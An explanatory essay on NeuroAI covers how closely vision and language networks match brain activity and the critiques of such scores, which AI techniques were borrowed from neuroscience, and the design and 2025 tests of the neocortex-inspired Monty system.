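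Other researchers drew a weaker conclusion. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) claims there is "at least some correspondence" between language models and the brain's language areas, but not a one-to-one match. Language models also learn things that are not part of ordinary human language, such as when a line of text will break.

### Do more capable networks resemble the brain more?

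If resembling the brain is what makes networks capable, similarity and capability should keep rising together. In vision they rise together at first and then part. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 vision models on different numbers of images. They compared the models with recordings from four visual areas, and also checked whether the models confused the same objects as primates do. Two curves summarise the results, where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 arithmetic operations (FLOPs):

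brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the brain score levels off at 0.48 while the behaviour score slowly approaches a perfect 1. On these curves, raising the computation a thousandfold, from 10^17 to 10^20 operations, lifts the brain score from 0.35 to 0.44 and the behaviour score from 0.19 to 0.47. The larger networks make more primate-like mistakes without a matching gain in primate-like activity. The pattern was the same when networks were trained without labels.

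The same experiments tested whether a brain-inspired design helps. With few training images, CORnet-S's brain-like structure made up for the lack of data, giving it higher similarity scores than ordinary networks. With more images, the scores converged. Gokce and colleagues found the same pattern in eight sets of recordings from monkeys and humans, and at larger scales vision transformers could overtake CORnet-S.

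Linsley and colleagues were more pessimistic. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for such comparisons, models became better at predicting the responses of neurons in inferotemporal cortex until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation. Models with higher accuracy predicted the responses less well. The team then tested hundreds of models on new recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes, and found a similar reversal. Of these models, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

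To find out why, the team asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object, then compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images. More accurate networks relied increasingly on other cues, including backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks to use the features people had marked made them better at predicting activity in inferotemporal cortex. The divergence therefore seems to come from training that rewards accuracy and lets networks use any cue that works, rather than from something built into artificial networks.

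Researchers have not settled whether similarity falls or merely stops rising. The later study by Gokce and colleagues included some well-known models from the library that Linsley and colleagues used, and these followed the curves that level off. Averaged over all eight sets of recordings, similarity still rose slightly with accuracy, but by less and less. A plateau is therefore better supported than a general decline, although similarity may decline in particular brain areas. Either way, object recognition has continued to improve long after similarity stopped keeping pace.

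In language models, similarity to the brain and test performance diverge even earlier. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. The models' similarity to the language network, a group of areas on the left side of the brain that respond selectively to language, hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or fell. Scores on grammar tests levelled off at about the same stage, but scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning kept rising.

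People spend longer reading words that they find hard to predict, and early in training the models predicted the same words poorly. This correlation also weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

People do most of their reasoning outside the language network. Patients with damage confined to this network can lose their language and still do mathematics, so there is little reason to expect a model to become more like it as the model's reasoning improves. The title's claim that language models "outgrow" the language network is therefore easy to overinterpret. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing models with the areas that people use for difficult problems and for understanding other minds. If similarity to those areas kept rising with reasoning ability, the apparent split would be partly a result of comparing models with the wrong part of the brain.

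Some evidence supports the opposite view. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, compared 23 models with brain scans and found that larger models and models with more training data were more brain-like. But they used a different measure, based on whether a model and a brain treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that this measure was worse than a linear map at telling real text from random tokens. They also found that size no longer reliably predicted similarity when they compared the same number of units from each model. A larger model has more units for a linear map to use, which can raise its score even if its processing is no more brain-like.

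A more direct approach is to change how similar a model is to the brain and see how its abilities change. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting the same text well. The models became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The researchers concluded that similarity to the brain is crucial for strong linguistic performance. A more cautious explanation is that grammar and meaning help to predict both brain activity and the answers to language tests, so training a model to predict brain activity badly also makes it worse at the tests.

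In the reverse experiment, Gokce and colleagues trained a vision transformer further on brain recordings. Its average similarity score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Both changes are small, but they do not suggest that making a good network more brain-like improves it.

### What a high score can and cannot show

All of these findings depend on the assumption that a high score shows that a network works like the brain. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues challenged this in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). In ordinary photographs, many features occur together. Bananas are both yellow and curved, so a network that detects yellow could predict the activity of a neuron that detects curves. Only an experiment that separates the two features, for example with blue bananas, would reveal the difference. Bowers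 and colleagues argued that networks with high scores often fail such controlled tests, and that psychologists' experiments on human vision should count for more than predictions about uncontrolled photographs.

James DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf and others replied that the critics had no better model to offer, and that the remedy was to add more comparisons with human behaviour to shared benchmarks. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it does not answer the charge that the scores exaggerate the resemblance, because the best available model can still work quite differently from the brain.

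Hadidi and colleagues found a more specific problem in the 2021 language results. In one of the experiments, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Schrimpf's team had assigned sentences at random to the fitting set or the test set, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage were often split between the two. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so recordings from neighbouring sentences look alike. A map fitted to some of these recordings can therefore predict others without capturing anything about language.

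To demonstrate this, the researchers built a dummy model that contained no words. It recorded only which items came from the same passage or story and how close together they were. With the random split, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three data sets. It also accounted for over 80 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained in one set, over half in another and nearly everything in the third. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the dummy model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's dropped but stayed clearly above zero.

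After the correction, some of the best-known conclusions did not hold. One-directional transformers such as GPT-2 no longer had a consistent advantage over other designs, including recurrent networks. Hadidi and colleagues could also explain all of the surprisingly high scores that untrained transformers had earned in 2021 by simple features, such as a word's position and the rate at which words appeared. Those scores had seemed to show that the architecture itself was brain-like.

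This only partly affects the later language study. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, which halved the raw scores of trained models but avoided the problem of neighbouring sentences. Their untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones, and did best when they had information about word order. The team took this as a sign that combining words in context makes a model brain-like, but it may instead reflect the position of words in the text, given the results of Hadidi and colleagues. The rise in similarity during training is harder to explain by word position, which does not change as a model learns.

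*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) also supports the defenders. One worry was that language models score well only because they have so many units that a map can always find some useful combination. Parra still found the correlations after compressing the models' activity into fewer dimensions, and confirmed them with new measures of similarity. Some of the resemblance in language is therefore real, though less than the early figure of 100 per cent implied.

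*Only Brains Align with Brains* describes a harder test for vision models. Each visual area is more similar to some areas than to others, and this pattern is very stable across people. A model of one area should therefore reproduce that area's pattern of similarities with the rest. Even top-scoring models often failed this test, and models with nearly equal scores gave very different results. The paper suggests a lower standard for models used to predict brain activity than for models meant to explain how the visual cortex works.

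A high score on properly separated stimuli shows that the network contains information from which a simple weighted sum can predict part of the brain's response. Researchers can therefore use such a network to run preliminary experiments on a computer. But the score does not establish that the network and the brain use the same algorithm. A sundial's reading, for example, predicts a quartz clock's reading very well, even though the two have no mechanism in common.

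The score doesn't measure capability either, since the best networks now differ far more in what they can do than in how well they match the brain. It can also level off even if networks are still becoming more like the brain. Gokce and colleagues found that using more brain recordings to fit the map raised scores more than any change they made to the networks, and the fitted curves for four of the eight data sets headed towards a perfect score. A shortage of data may therefore explain some of the measured gap between networks and brains.

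Researchers can learn more from each recording by choosing stimuli on which rival models of the brain disagree, an approach the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). A recording can favour one model over another only if the two predict different responses to the image shown, and they may predict the same response to an ordinary photograph.

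### Networks trained on brain activity

Foundation models of the brain are a newer kind of large network that researchers train directly on brain recordings from many people or animals. One of them is Meta's TRIBE v2. According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* (2026), its predictions of a group's average brain activity correlate at about 0.4 with the cleanest recordings. For people outside its training data, it predicts the group's average response better than most of those people's own scans do. It also reproduces classic findings, such as the brain area that responds to faces.

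In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body too. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in such models. The teams expect them to keep improving with more data, as language models did. Brunton's contribution to the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues is titled "The future of NeuroAI is embodied".

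The models' success at prediction does not settle the dispute. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* notes that large groups of neurons tend to produce a limited set of collective patterns, which are similar across individuals and often across related tasks. A powerful statistical model can learn those patterns from enough recordings whether or not it generates them as the brain does. Resemblance to the brain is also weaker evidence here than it was in 2014, when Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects matched monkey neurons. A network trained on brain recordings is expected to match the brain because it was trained to do so.

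Experimenting on such a model can still help explain the brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) suggests treating AI models as biologists treat mice or fruit flies, which are useful despite their differences from people. Researchers could remove part of the model, see which predictions fail, and look for the same effect in a brain.

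## How much of AI's progress came from studying the brain?

A network's activity can resemble the brain's even if none of its designers had the brain in mind, so the resemblance doesn't show that neuroscience helped to build AI. That has to be judged from the history of each invention. Some ideas came from recordings of neurons, while in other cases engineers invented a method and neuroscientists later found something like it in the brain.

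### The perceptron

In an essay for The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series, Zador argues that AI owes neuroscience a great deal. His first example is the computer itself. In his 1945 report on the design of EDVAC, one of the first modern computers, John von Neumann devoted a chapter to whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like, and the only work he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's paper on networks of on/off neurons.

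In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learned from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It learned by changing the strengths of its connections. Zador traces this idea to neuroscientists such as Donald Hebb, who had argued in 1949 that learning and memory reside in the synapses.

Rosenblatt followed Hebb in placing learning in the connections between cells, but he differed on how those connections change. Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together, which doesn't take errors into account. The best-known version of the perceptron's rule changes the connection weights only after a wrong answer.

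The perceptron also had a serious weakness, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised in 1969. Suppose a unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It switches on whenever the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, t. With both inputs off, the sum is 0, so t must be at least 0 to keep the unit off. With one input on, the sum is that input's weight, so each weight must be greater than t. But then:

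first weight + second weight > 2t ≥ t

The unit therefore also switches on when both inputs are on, which is wrong, and no amount of training can fix it. A network with a middle layer can solve the problem, but researchers needed a good way to train such networks. Backpropagation became the standard method, and it came more from calculus than from studying the brain.

The vision scientist Shimon Ullman describes today's deep networks as the product of a "highly reductionist" approach to modelling the cortex. They kept very little biological detail, only the idea of simple units that learn through their connections, but every neural network since the perceptron has relied on that idea.

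### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

The convolutional network, a design for recognising images, draws more specifically on brain research. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to light in one small region of the retina, called the cell's receptive field. They named these simple cells, and later described complex cells, which respond to a feature anywhere within a larger region.

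Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1980 neocognitron. Each unit in one layer detects a feature in a small patch of the image. Each unit in the next layer responds if any of several neighbouring units in the first has detected the feature, and the pair of layers then repeats. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. Such networks came to dominate computer vision as computers became faster and image collections grew.

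The design also contains an assumption that did not come from the cortex. All the units that look for a particular feature share the same weights, so a detector for vertical edges works identically at every point in the image. This greatly reduces what the network has to learn. For a layer of 10,000 units that each look at a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, the numbers are:

separate weights: 10,000 × 25 = 250,000

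shared weights: 25

Real simple cells differ from one another. Hubel and Wiesel's first study found receptive fields of different shapes, some more than twice as wide as others, and in 1974 they reported that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Engineers took the layered arrangement from the visual cortex, but part of what made it practical was sharing weights, which treats the cells as identical copies. Although the recordings contradict that assumption, it makes sense for pictures because a cup looks much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right.

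Neuroscience also gained from this work. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Zador says that many vision researchers who followed Hubel and Wiesel underestimated how hard vision was. They expected to explain it by describing what cells in each brain area respond to. Building machines that could see reasonably well from such descriptions and later ideas took decades of work and a great deal of computing power.

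### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology than to neuroscience. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto studied how animals learn to expect a reward, as a dog does when a bell regularly precedes food. They wanted to explain this learning and to build machines that could do it.

The method that emerged, temporal-difference learning, trains a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation will bring. The system does not wait for the final outcome before it learns. At each step, it compares its old estimate with what it has just found out:

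error = reward + value of new situation − value of old situation

It then adds the error, multiplied by a learning rate, to the value of the old situation.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and then an animal receives juice worth 1. All values start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the tone rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the value of the light rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of only 0.5.

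After many trials, both values are close to 1, and neither the tone nor the juice produces much error. The light still does, because nothing predicts it. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s showed the same pattern in neurons that release dopamine. At first the neurons fired when the monkey received unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and their activity dipped when the juice did not come. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how these recordings matched the algorithm, nine years after Sutton had published a full account of it.

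Sutton and Barto knew the psychology well, but that knowledge alone did not lead them to temporal-difference learning. They published a major paper on animal learning in 1981, but used the method only when they returned to the subject in 1990, with largely the same experiments to explain. In the meantime they had worked out the mathematical problem that a learner has to solve, and the solution turned out to explain the animals' behavior better too.

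Neuroscience has often taken theories from engineering. For example, its account of how the senses encode information efficiently came from Claude Shannon's work on telecommunications.

### Replay in DeepMind's Atari system

DeepMind's 2013 system, which learned to play Atari video games such as Pong, combined a convolutional network with a form of temporal-difference learning. It also stored its experiences and later trained on them again. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the system as partly a "digital echo" of dopamine-based learning and of replay in the hippocampus, and suggests that it marked the peak of optimism about brain-inspired AI.

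In hippocampal replay, cells that fired one after another while a rat ran through a maze fire again in the same order while it rests or sleeps. DeepMind's Atari system saved each step of a game as a record of the screen, the move, the reward and the next screen, but trained on records drawn at random. DeepMind broke up the order deliberately, because successive screens are almost identical and a network that trains on them in sequence tends to adapt too much to whatever is happening at that moment.

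It is also unclear how much of the idea came from studying the brain. Computer scientist Long-Ji Lin was already using replay in reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their evidence of it in sleeping rats. But according to MIT's Picower Institute, DeepMind neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick has said that replay research at MIT directly influenced how programmers design algorithms that learn from past performance. DeepMind researchers later co-authored a study with evidence that people use replay too.

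Neuroscience probably gave DeepMind a reason to take an existing technique seriously. Hassabis and colleagues count this among the main benefits of studying the brain. It is a real contribution, but a smaller one than inventing the technique.

Later histories can easily overstate the brain's influence. Zador's essay traces dropout, another common technique, to random activity in the brain. In dropout, the training program switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. But when Geoffrey Hinton and the other inventors described the method in full in 2014, they said their motivation came from a theory that sexual reproduction evolved because it favours genes that work well in many combinations.

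### The transformer

Zador is one of the strongest advocates of NeuroAI, the field that joins neuroscience and AI. Yet he told Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counterexample" to its successes, because they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain. He attributes transformers' success to how well they suit graphics processors, the chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once.

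The design's history supports him, because researchers developed it to solve engineering problems. They added attention to translation networks in 2014 because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2017 a team at Google kept attention but removed the loops that made networks process words one at a time, so chips could work on all the words of a training text in parallel.

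Fellous and colleagues are more generous to neuroscience. They liken attention in a transformer to contextual modulation in the cortex, in which the context of a stimulus changes how a neuron responds to it. Some cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond differently to the same edge depending on which side of it the object lies. A transformer likewise processes a word differently depending on the words around it. But Fellous and colleagues admit that the transformer's version is rather abstract, and they contrast its dense multiplications with the sparse activity that saves the brain energy. The similarity is also weak evidence of where the idea for attention in transformers came from.

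A transformer is still made of simple units with adjustable connections, an idea it inherited from the perceptron. It therefore owes something to neuroscience, as almost all modern AI does, but its designers borrowed very little else from the field.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against copying human intelligence comes from one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a general conclusion from 70 years of AI research. The argument has four main premises:

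1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within a few years.
2. Researchers tend to build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short term.
3. In the long run this approach stops producing gains, and it makes systems too complicated to take full advantage of more computation.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery, and let machines find the detail for themselves.

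One example is chess, where Deep Blue relied on massive search while many researchers were still trying to capture how people understand the game. Another is speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entrants that used expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much more computation.

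These examples are evidence against building in what Sutton calls "how we think we think". That phrase covers a grandmaster's rules of thumb, but not necessarily a learning rule found in the brain. If all areas of the neocortex do run one learning algorithm, the neocortex is a good example of what Sutton recommends.

Sutton also notes that modern vision systems still use convolution, though researchers discarded earlier methods of looking for edges and simple shapes. Convolution is a built-in assumption, partly copied from the brain, and it kept working as computers grew more powerful. The lesson therefore allows some built-in structure, as long as it is simple and makes good use of more computation.

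Sutton's argument is much stronger against copying the brain's anatomy in detail. The brain-like CORnet-S lost its advantage once training images were plentiful, as his premises imply it would, even though its built-in knowledge came from anatomy rather than introspection.

Even so, the lesson generalises from a handful of fields where computation and data became plentiful. It applies less where they remain scarce, as in a robot that runs on a battery and has to learn a task from a few attempts. Animal brains face similar limits, so they may still be a good place to look for solutions.

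The Asterisk essay says that many AI researchers had accepted Sutton's bitter lesson by about 2020. It argues that researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals, which determine what a system learns to do, and it proposes that engineers borrow these signals from the brain next. Sutton's argument does not clearly rule this out. A long list of hand-written rewards would look like the built-in knowledge that Sutton argues against, but engineers could also search for good rewards automatically, much as evolution did.

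### What citations can measure

The neuroscientist Renato Duarte examined which papers researchers cite to find evidence of borrowing between neuroscience and AI. His results, presented in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), show a real but narrow connection that is gaining momentum. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks the machinery and operating principles behind recent achievements in AI owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience.

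This fits the individual cases, since Hebb's idea dates from 1949 and Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings from 1959. It also fits an earlier citation study, *evolution of AI* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which found that AI research relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science.

One of two replies to Duarte on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argues that citations may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. The argument has some merit, because hardly anyone cites a method's origins once it is standard. Few users of convolutional networks mention Hubel and Wiesel, for example. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist interviewed in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), is an example of someone who has worked in both fields. He has spent almost two decades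 at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford.

A career in both neuroscience and AI shows only that a researcher could have brought ideas from one to the other. Sutton and Barto knew a great deal about animal learning, but they still had to work out the mathematics themselves. To establish influence, a historian would need to find a particular idea that someone brought from neuroscience and show what it changed in AI.

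The other reply argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers amounts to a substantial footprint, but their share of the field could still be shrinking. If the number rose from 100 in 1,000 to 500 in 20,000, it would have grown fivefold while the share fell from 10 to 2.5 per cent. The absolute number is the better measure of how much brain-inspired research there is, but the share better reflects how much the field as a whole depends on it. Neither measures the importance of individual papers, and one idea can be worth more than thousands of routine studies.

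According to the same reply, many design choices in current AI tools also parallel supposed properties of the brain. As with attention, a parallel is evidence of borrowing only if someone can show that the designers knew about the brain's version and used it.

In their workshop report, Fellous and colleagues, who favour NeuroAI, list a shortage of "success stories", or at least of visible ones, among the field's weaknesses. They also complain that most AI researchers do not care about neuroscience.

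### From past borrowing to the next step

This record is a poor guide to how often brain-inspired research will succeed. It consists mostly of successes, and nobody has kept a list of the ideas from neuroscience that engineers tried and abandoned. Without that list, we can't tell whether a new idea from the brain is more likely to succeed than one from mathematics.

The transformer involved little new borrowing from the brain, so a major advance need not depend on it. Where borrowing has worked, engineers took simple, general ideas, often decades old, and dropped the biological details that got in their way. This favours looking for broad principles in the brain over reproducing its circuits.

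Zador's own experience is a reason for caution about claims that machines can't do something without a particular feature of the brain. Until the week he first used ChatGPT, he believed that no language model would be any good without grounding, meaning a connection between words and the physical world. He had argued about this with people at Google and DeepMind who were already using such models. For a while, ChatGPT still failed when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 later explained the problem at length.

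He still expects neuroscience to help with some things animals do well, such as learning from little data and balancing many competing goals. He also thinks spikes could reduce AI's energy use. The Transmitter's interview with Sussillo similarly suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while researchers may still discover things in the brain that help AI in the long term. The brain's solutions still work, though cheaper computation reduces the need to borrow them in some of these areas.

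Studying the brain can also help engineers judge methods they already have. Sutton had already developed the temporal-difference algorithm when dopamine recordings suggested that brains had evolved something close to it. This is some evidence that the method is useful for more than video games, though it doesn't show what else a machine would need.

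## What have machines modelled on the neocortex achieved?

Engineers who borrowed successfully from the brain usually took only one idea. Hawkins's group has tried to take more, building two systems over two decades around its theories of the neocortex. The current one, Monty, recognises household objects by moving a small sensor over them. It learns from very little data and forgets little, but it has no language. A puzzle solver and a language model, both from 2025, also took part of their design from the brain. In all these cases, a good result does not show whether the brain-like part produced it.

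### Hierarchical temporal memory

Numenta's first system was hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), which learns sequences and predicts what comes next. Its units copy a feature of real neurons that ordinary artificial units lack. A neuron can have thousands of synapses, but only the few hundred near its cell body can make it fire. According to Byrnes's summary in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, Hawkins thinks the more distant synapses make predictions. When 10 to 40 neighbouring synapses are active together, they raise the neuron's voltage slightly without making it fire. If the expected input then arrives, the neuron fires a moment before its neighbours and silences them, so an expected input activates far fewer cells than a surprising one.

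HTM also copies the brain's sparse activity. At any moment only about 2 per cent of neurons are firing, or 200 in a group of 10,000. Two random patterns of 200 cells share only about four cells (2 per cent of 200), so the system rarely confuses them. A cell can even recognise a pattern by monitoring just 15 of its 200 cells, because the chance that an unrelated pattern contains all 15 is tiny:

0.02^15 ≈ 3 × 10^−26

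Numenta used HTM mainly to spot anomalies in streams of data, such as the load on a computer server. In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins reported that HTM predicted demand for New York taxis about as accurately as the standard recurrent networks of the time, and adapted faster when the researchers altered the pattern of demand. These were respectable results on narrow tasks, but HTM never became a serious competitor in vision or language.

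Monty does not use HTM. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* explains that the team also left out sparse patterns and simulated neurons because it wanted a system that was easy to understand and debug. The team will consider adding them "where a clear case for a comparative advantage exists". The group that did most to promote these details has therefore built its current system without them.

### The Thousand Brains theory

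HTM suits melodies, where the next note depends on the notes before it. It suits touch less well, because what a finger feels next depends on where the finger moves. A finger on the rim of a cup could move to the handle or down to the base. To predict the next sensation, the brain needs to know where on the cup the finger is.

Hawkins proposes that each cortical column tracks its sensor's location in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. He thinks columns do this with something like grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered near the hippocampus and which help animals navigate. Byrnes gives a simplified example with three rings of 9, 10 and 11 cells. One cell is active in each ring, and every step to the right moves the activity one cell along in all three. The same combination returns only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 cells can distinguish 990 locations.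 The evidence for such cells is much weaker in the neocortex than near the hippocampus.

If each column tracks the location of its sensor, it can learn a whole object by sensing one small patch after another. A brain would then contain thousands of separate models of a coffee cup, which gives the theory its name. The columns reach agreement by voting, and Hawkins denies that the brain needs to merge their models into one master model.

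*Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) makes the radical proposal that even the primary visual cortex can learn and recognise complete three-dimensional objects. Neuroscientists usually describe this area as a detector of edges and other simple features, which later areas assemble into objects. On the paper's account, the connections from lower to higher areas are for representing objects made of smaller objects, such as a mug with a logo on it. The Thousand Brains Project admits it does not know exactly what the "whole objects" in the primary visual cortex would be.

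Hawkins also extends the theory to abstract thought. He proposes that every word and concept has a reference frame, and that solving an equation involves moving through one. This part of the theory matters most for human-level intelligence, but Byrnes found it sketchier than the rest.

### How Monty recognises an object

Monty is the first implementation of the theory and is named after Mountcastle. Its sensor module receives a 64 × 64 pixel depth image of a small patch of the object. For the point at the centre of the image, the module outputs the location, the directions in which the surface faces and curves, and other features such as colour.

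A learning module, Monty's version of a column, stores each report as a point in the object's reference frame. In the main experiments, the researchers tell Monty during training which object it is exploring and how the object is turned. Later it has to work out both. It keeps a long list of hypotheses, each of which combines an object, a rotation and a location on that object. Each time the sensor moves, the module does the following:

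1. It converts the movement into each hypothesis's coordinates and updates the location.
2. It looks up what the stored model contains near that location.
3. It compares this with what the sensor reports. A match adds evidence, and a surface facing the wrong way removes it. The wrong colour removes nothing, so Monty can still recognise a mug in an unfamiliar colour.
4. It stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others.

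Suppose Monty has learned a mug, with its handle on the right, and a bowl. A finger-like sensor first touches a rim. It then finds an upright wall four centimetres directly below. Finally, it moves to the right and finds a thin, curved bar. If each match counts as +1 and each mismatch as −1, the evidence is:

| Hypothesis | Rim | Upright wall | Bar on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, handle on the right | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
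| Mug, handle on the left | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bowl | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The wall counts against the bowl because a bowl's side curves inwards, so the bowl model has no upright surface there. The last touch shows which way round the mug is. If the mug is turned halfway round, moving right in the room means moving left in the mug's own coordinates, where the model has no handle. The real system starts with many more hypotheses, because the first touch could be anywhere on the rim, and its scores are not whole numbers.

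Monty can also choose where to touch next. It overlays its two most likely hypotheses and picks the point on the likelier one that is farthest from any point on the other. After the second touch above, both hypotheses are mugs, so the best place to touch is where the likelier one has its handle.

Voting reduces the need for movement. Suppose a second finger is touching the object six centimetres to the right of the first. For each of its hypotheses, the first finger's module calculates where on the object the second finger must be and sends the result to the second finger's module. If the second module already has a hypothesis near that location, that hypothesis gains evidence. The modules' hypotheses therefore have to match on the object's position and rotation as well as its name. In principle, a camera and a finger could vote together, because every module sends messages in the same format.

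### The 2025 tests

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues published the first quantitative tests of Monty in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). They ran the tests in a simulator with YCB, a collection of 77 household objects that robotics researchers often use. Monty learned each object in 14 orientations and then had to identify the object and its rotation.

| Test condition | Objects identified | Median rotation error |
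|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar orientations, noisy sensor | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, noisy sensor | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty's training included no noise or blue objects. Its result on the blue objects shows that it relies heavily on shape, whereas many image networks rely on texture. Monty also detected symmetry without being trained to. When it explored a plain cup and could not tell several rotations apart, it reported them all as equivalent, and the researchers measured its error from the one closest to the true rotation.

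They then compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. One of these networks had already trained on 14 million photographs, and another started from random weights. Both received whole images of the YCB objects, including depth, in the orientations that Monty had learned from. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers limited Monty to one fixed viewpoint and did not let it choose informative places to look.

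After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent of the objects in new orientations, compared with about 30 per cent for the network trained from scratch. Guessing would give 1.3 per cent. After eight views, Monty reached 88 per cent, though its average rotation error was still 46 degrees. The network trained from scratch needed 75 passes through the images to get its results. With one pass, which is all Monty had, it was never much better than guessing. The pre-trained network matched Monty at naming objects but was much worse at judging their rotation.

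The largest difference was in continual learning. The team taught each system one object at a time and repeatedly tested it on everything it had learned so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly over the 77 objects, while the pre-trained transformer kept overwriting what it had learned about earlier objects.

Monty also needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to train than the pre-trained transformer, and several orders of magnitude fewer than the one trained from scratch. The first figure overstates Monty's advantage, because most of the transformer's computation went into learning more than 21,000 categories of photograph, and the same pre-training can serve many other tasks. The computation Monty needs to recognise an object also rises in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, so a version that had learned 77,000 objects would need roughly a thousand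 times as much. Leadholm and colleagues expect future versions to reduce this computation by merging models and reusing parts.

### What the tests left out

The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert* announced that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more cautious, stating that its main purpose is not to argue that Monty is superior to all other learning systems. This caution is justified because the task involves single, rigid objects, and Monty is built to represent three-dimensional shape and rotation. A vision transformer has to learn these from examples, and the most heavily trained one in the comparison had learned from colour photographs without depth.

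Monty's advantage on forgetting may come from keeping memories separate, which needs no theory of the neocortex. Monty keeps a separate model of each object, so a new object cannot overwrite an old one. Leadholm and colleagues point out that the transformer has about 86 million adjustable numbers and Monty only about 4 million, so the advantage doesn't come from having more storage. An engineer could freeze a pre-trained network, save its output for every training image and identify a new image by finding the closest match. That system would not overwrite its memories either, and would have been a useful extra comparison.

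The paper did not test objects that move or change, objects made of other objects, or actions that alter the world. It also left out unsupervised learning, in which nobody tells the system what it is looking at, even though the designers consider it central to Monty.

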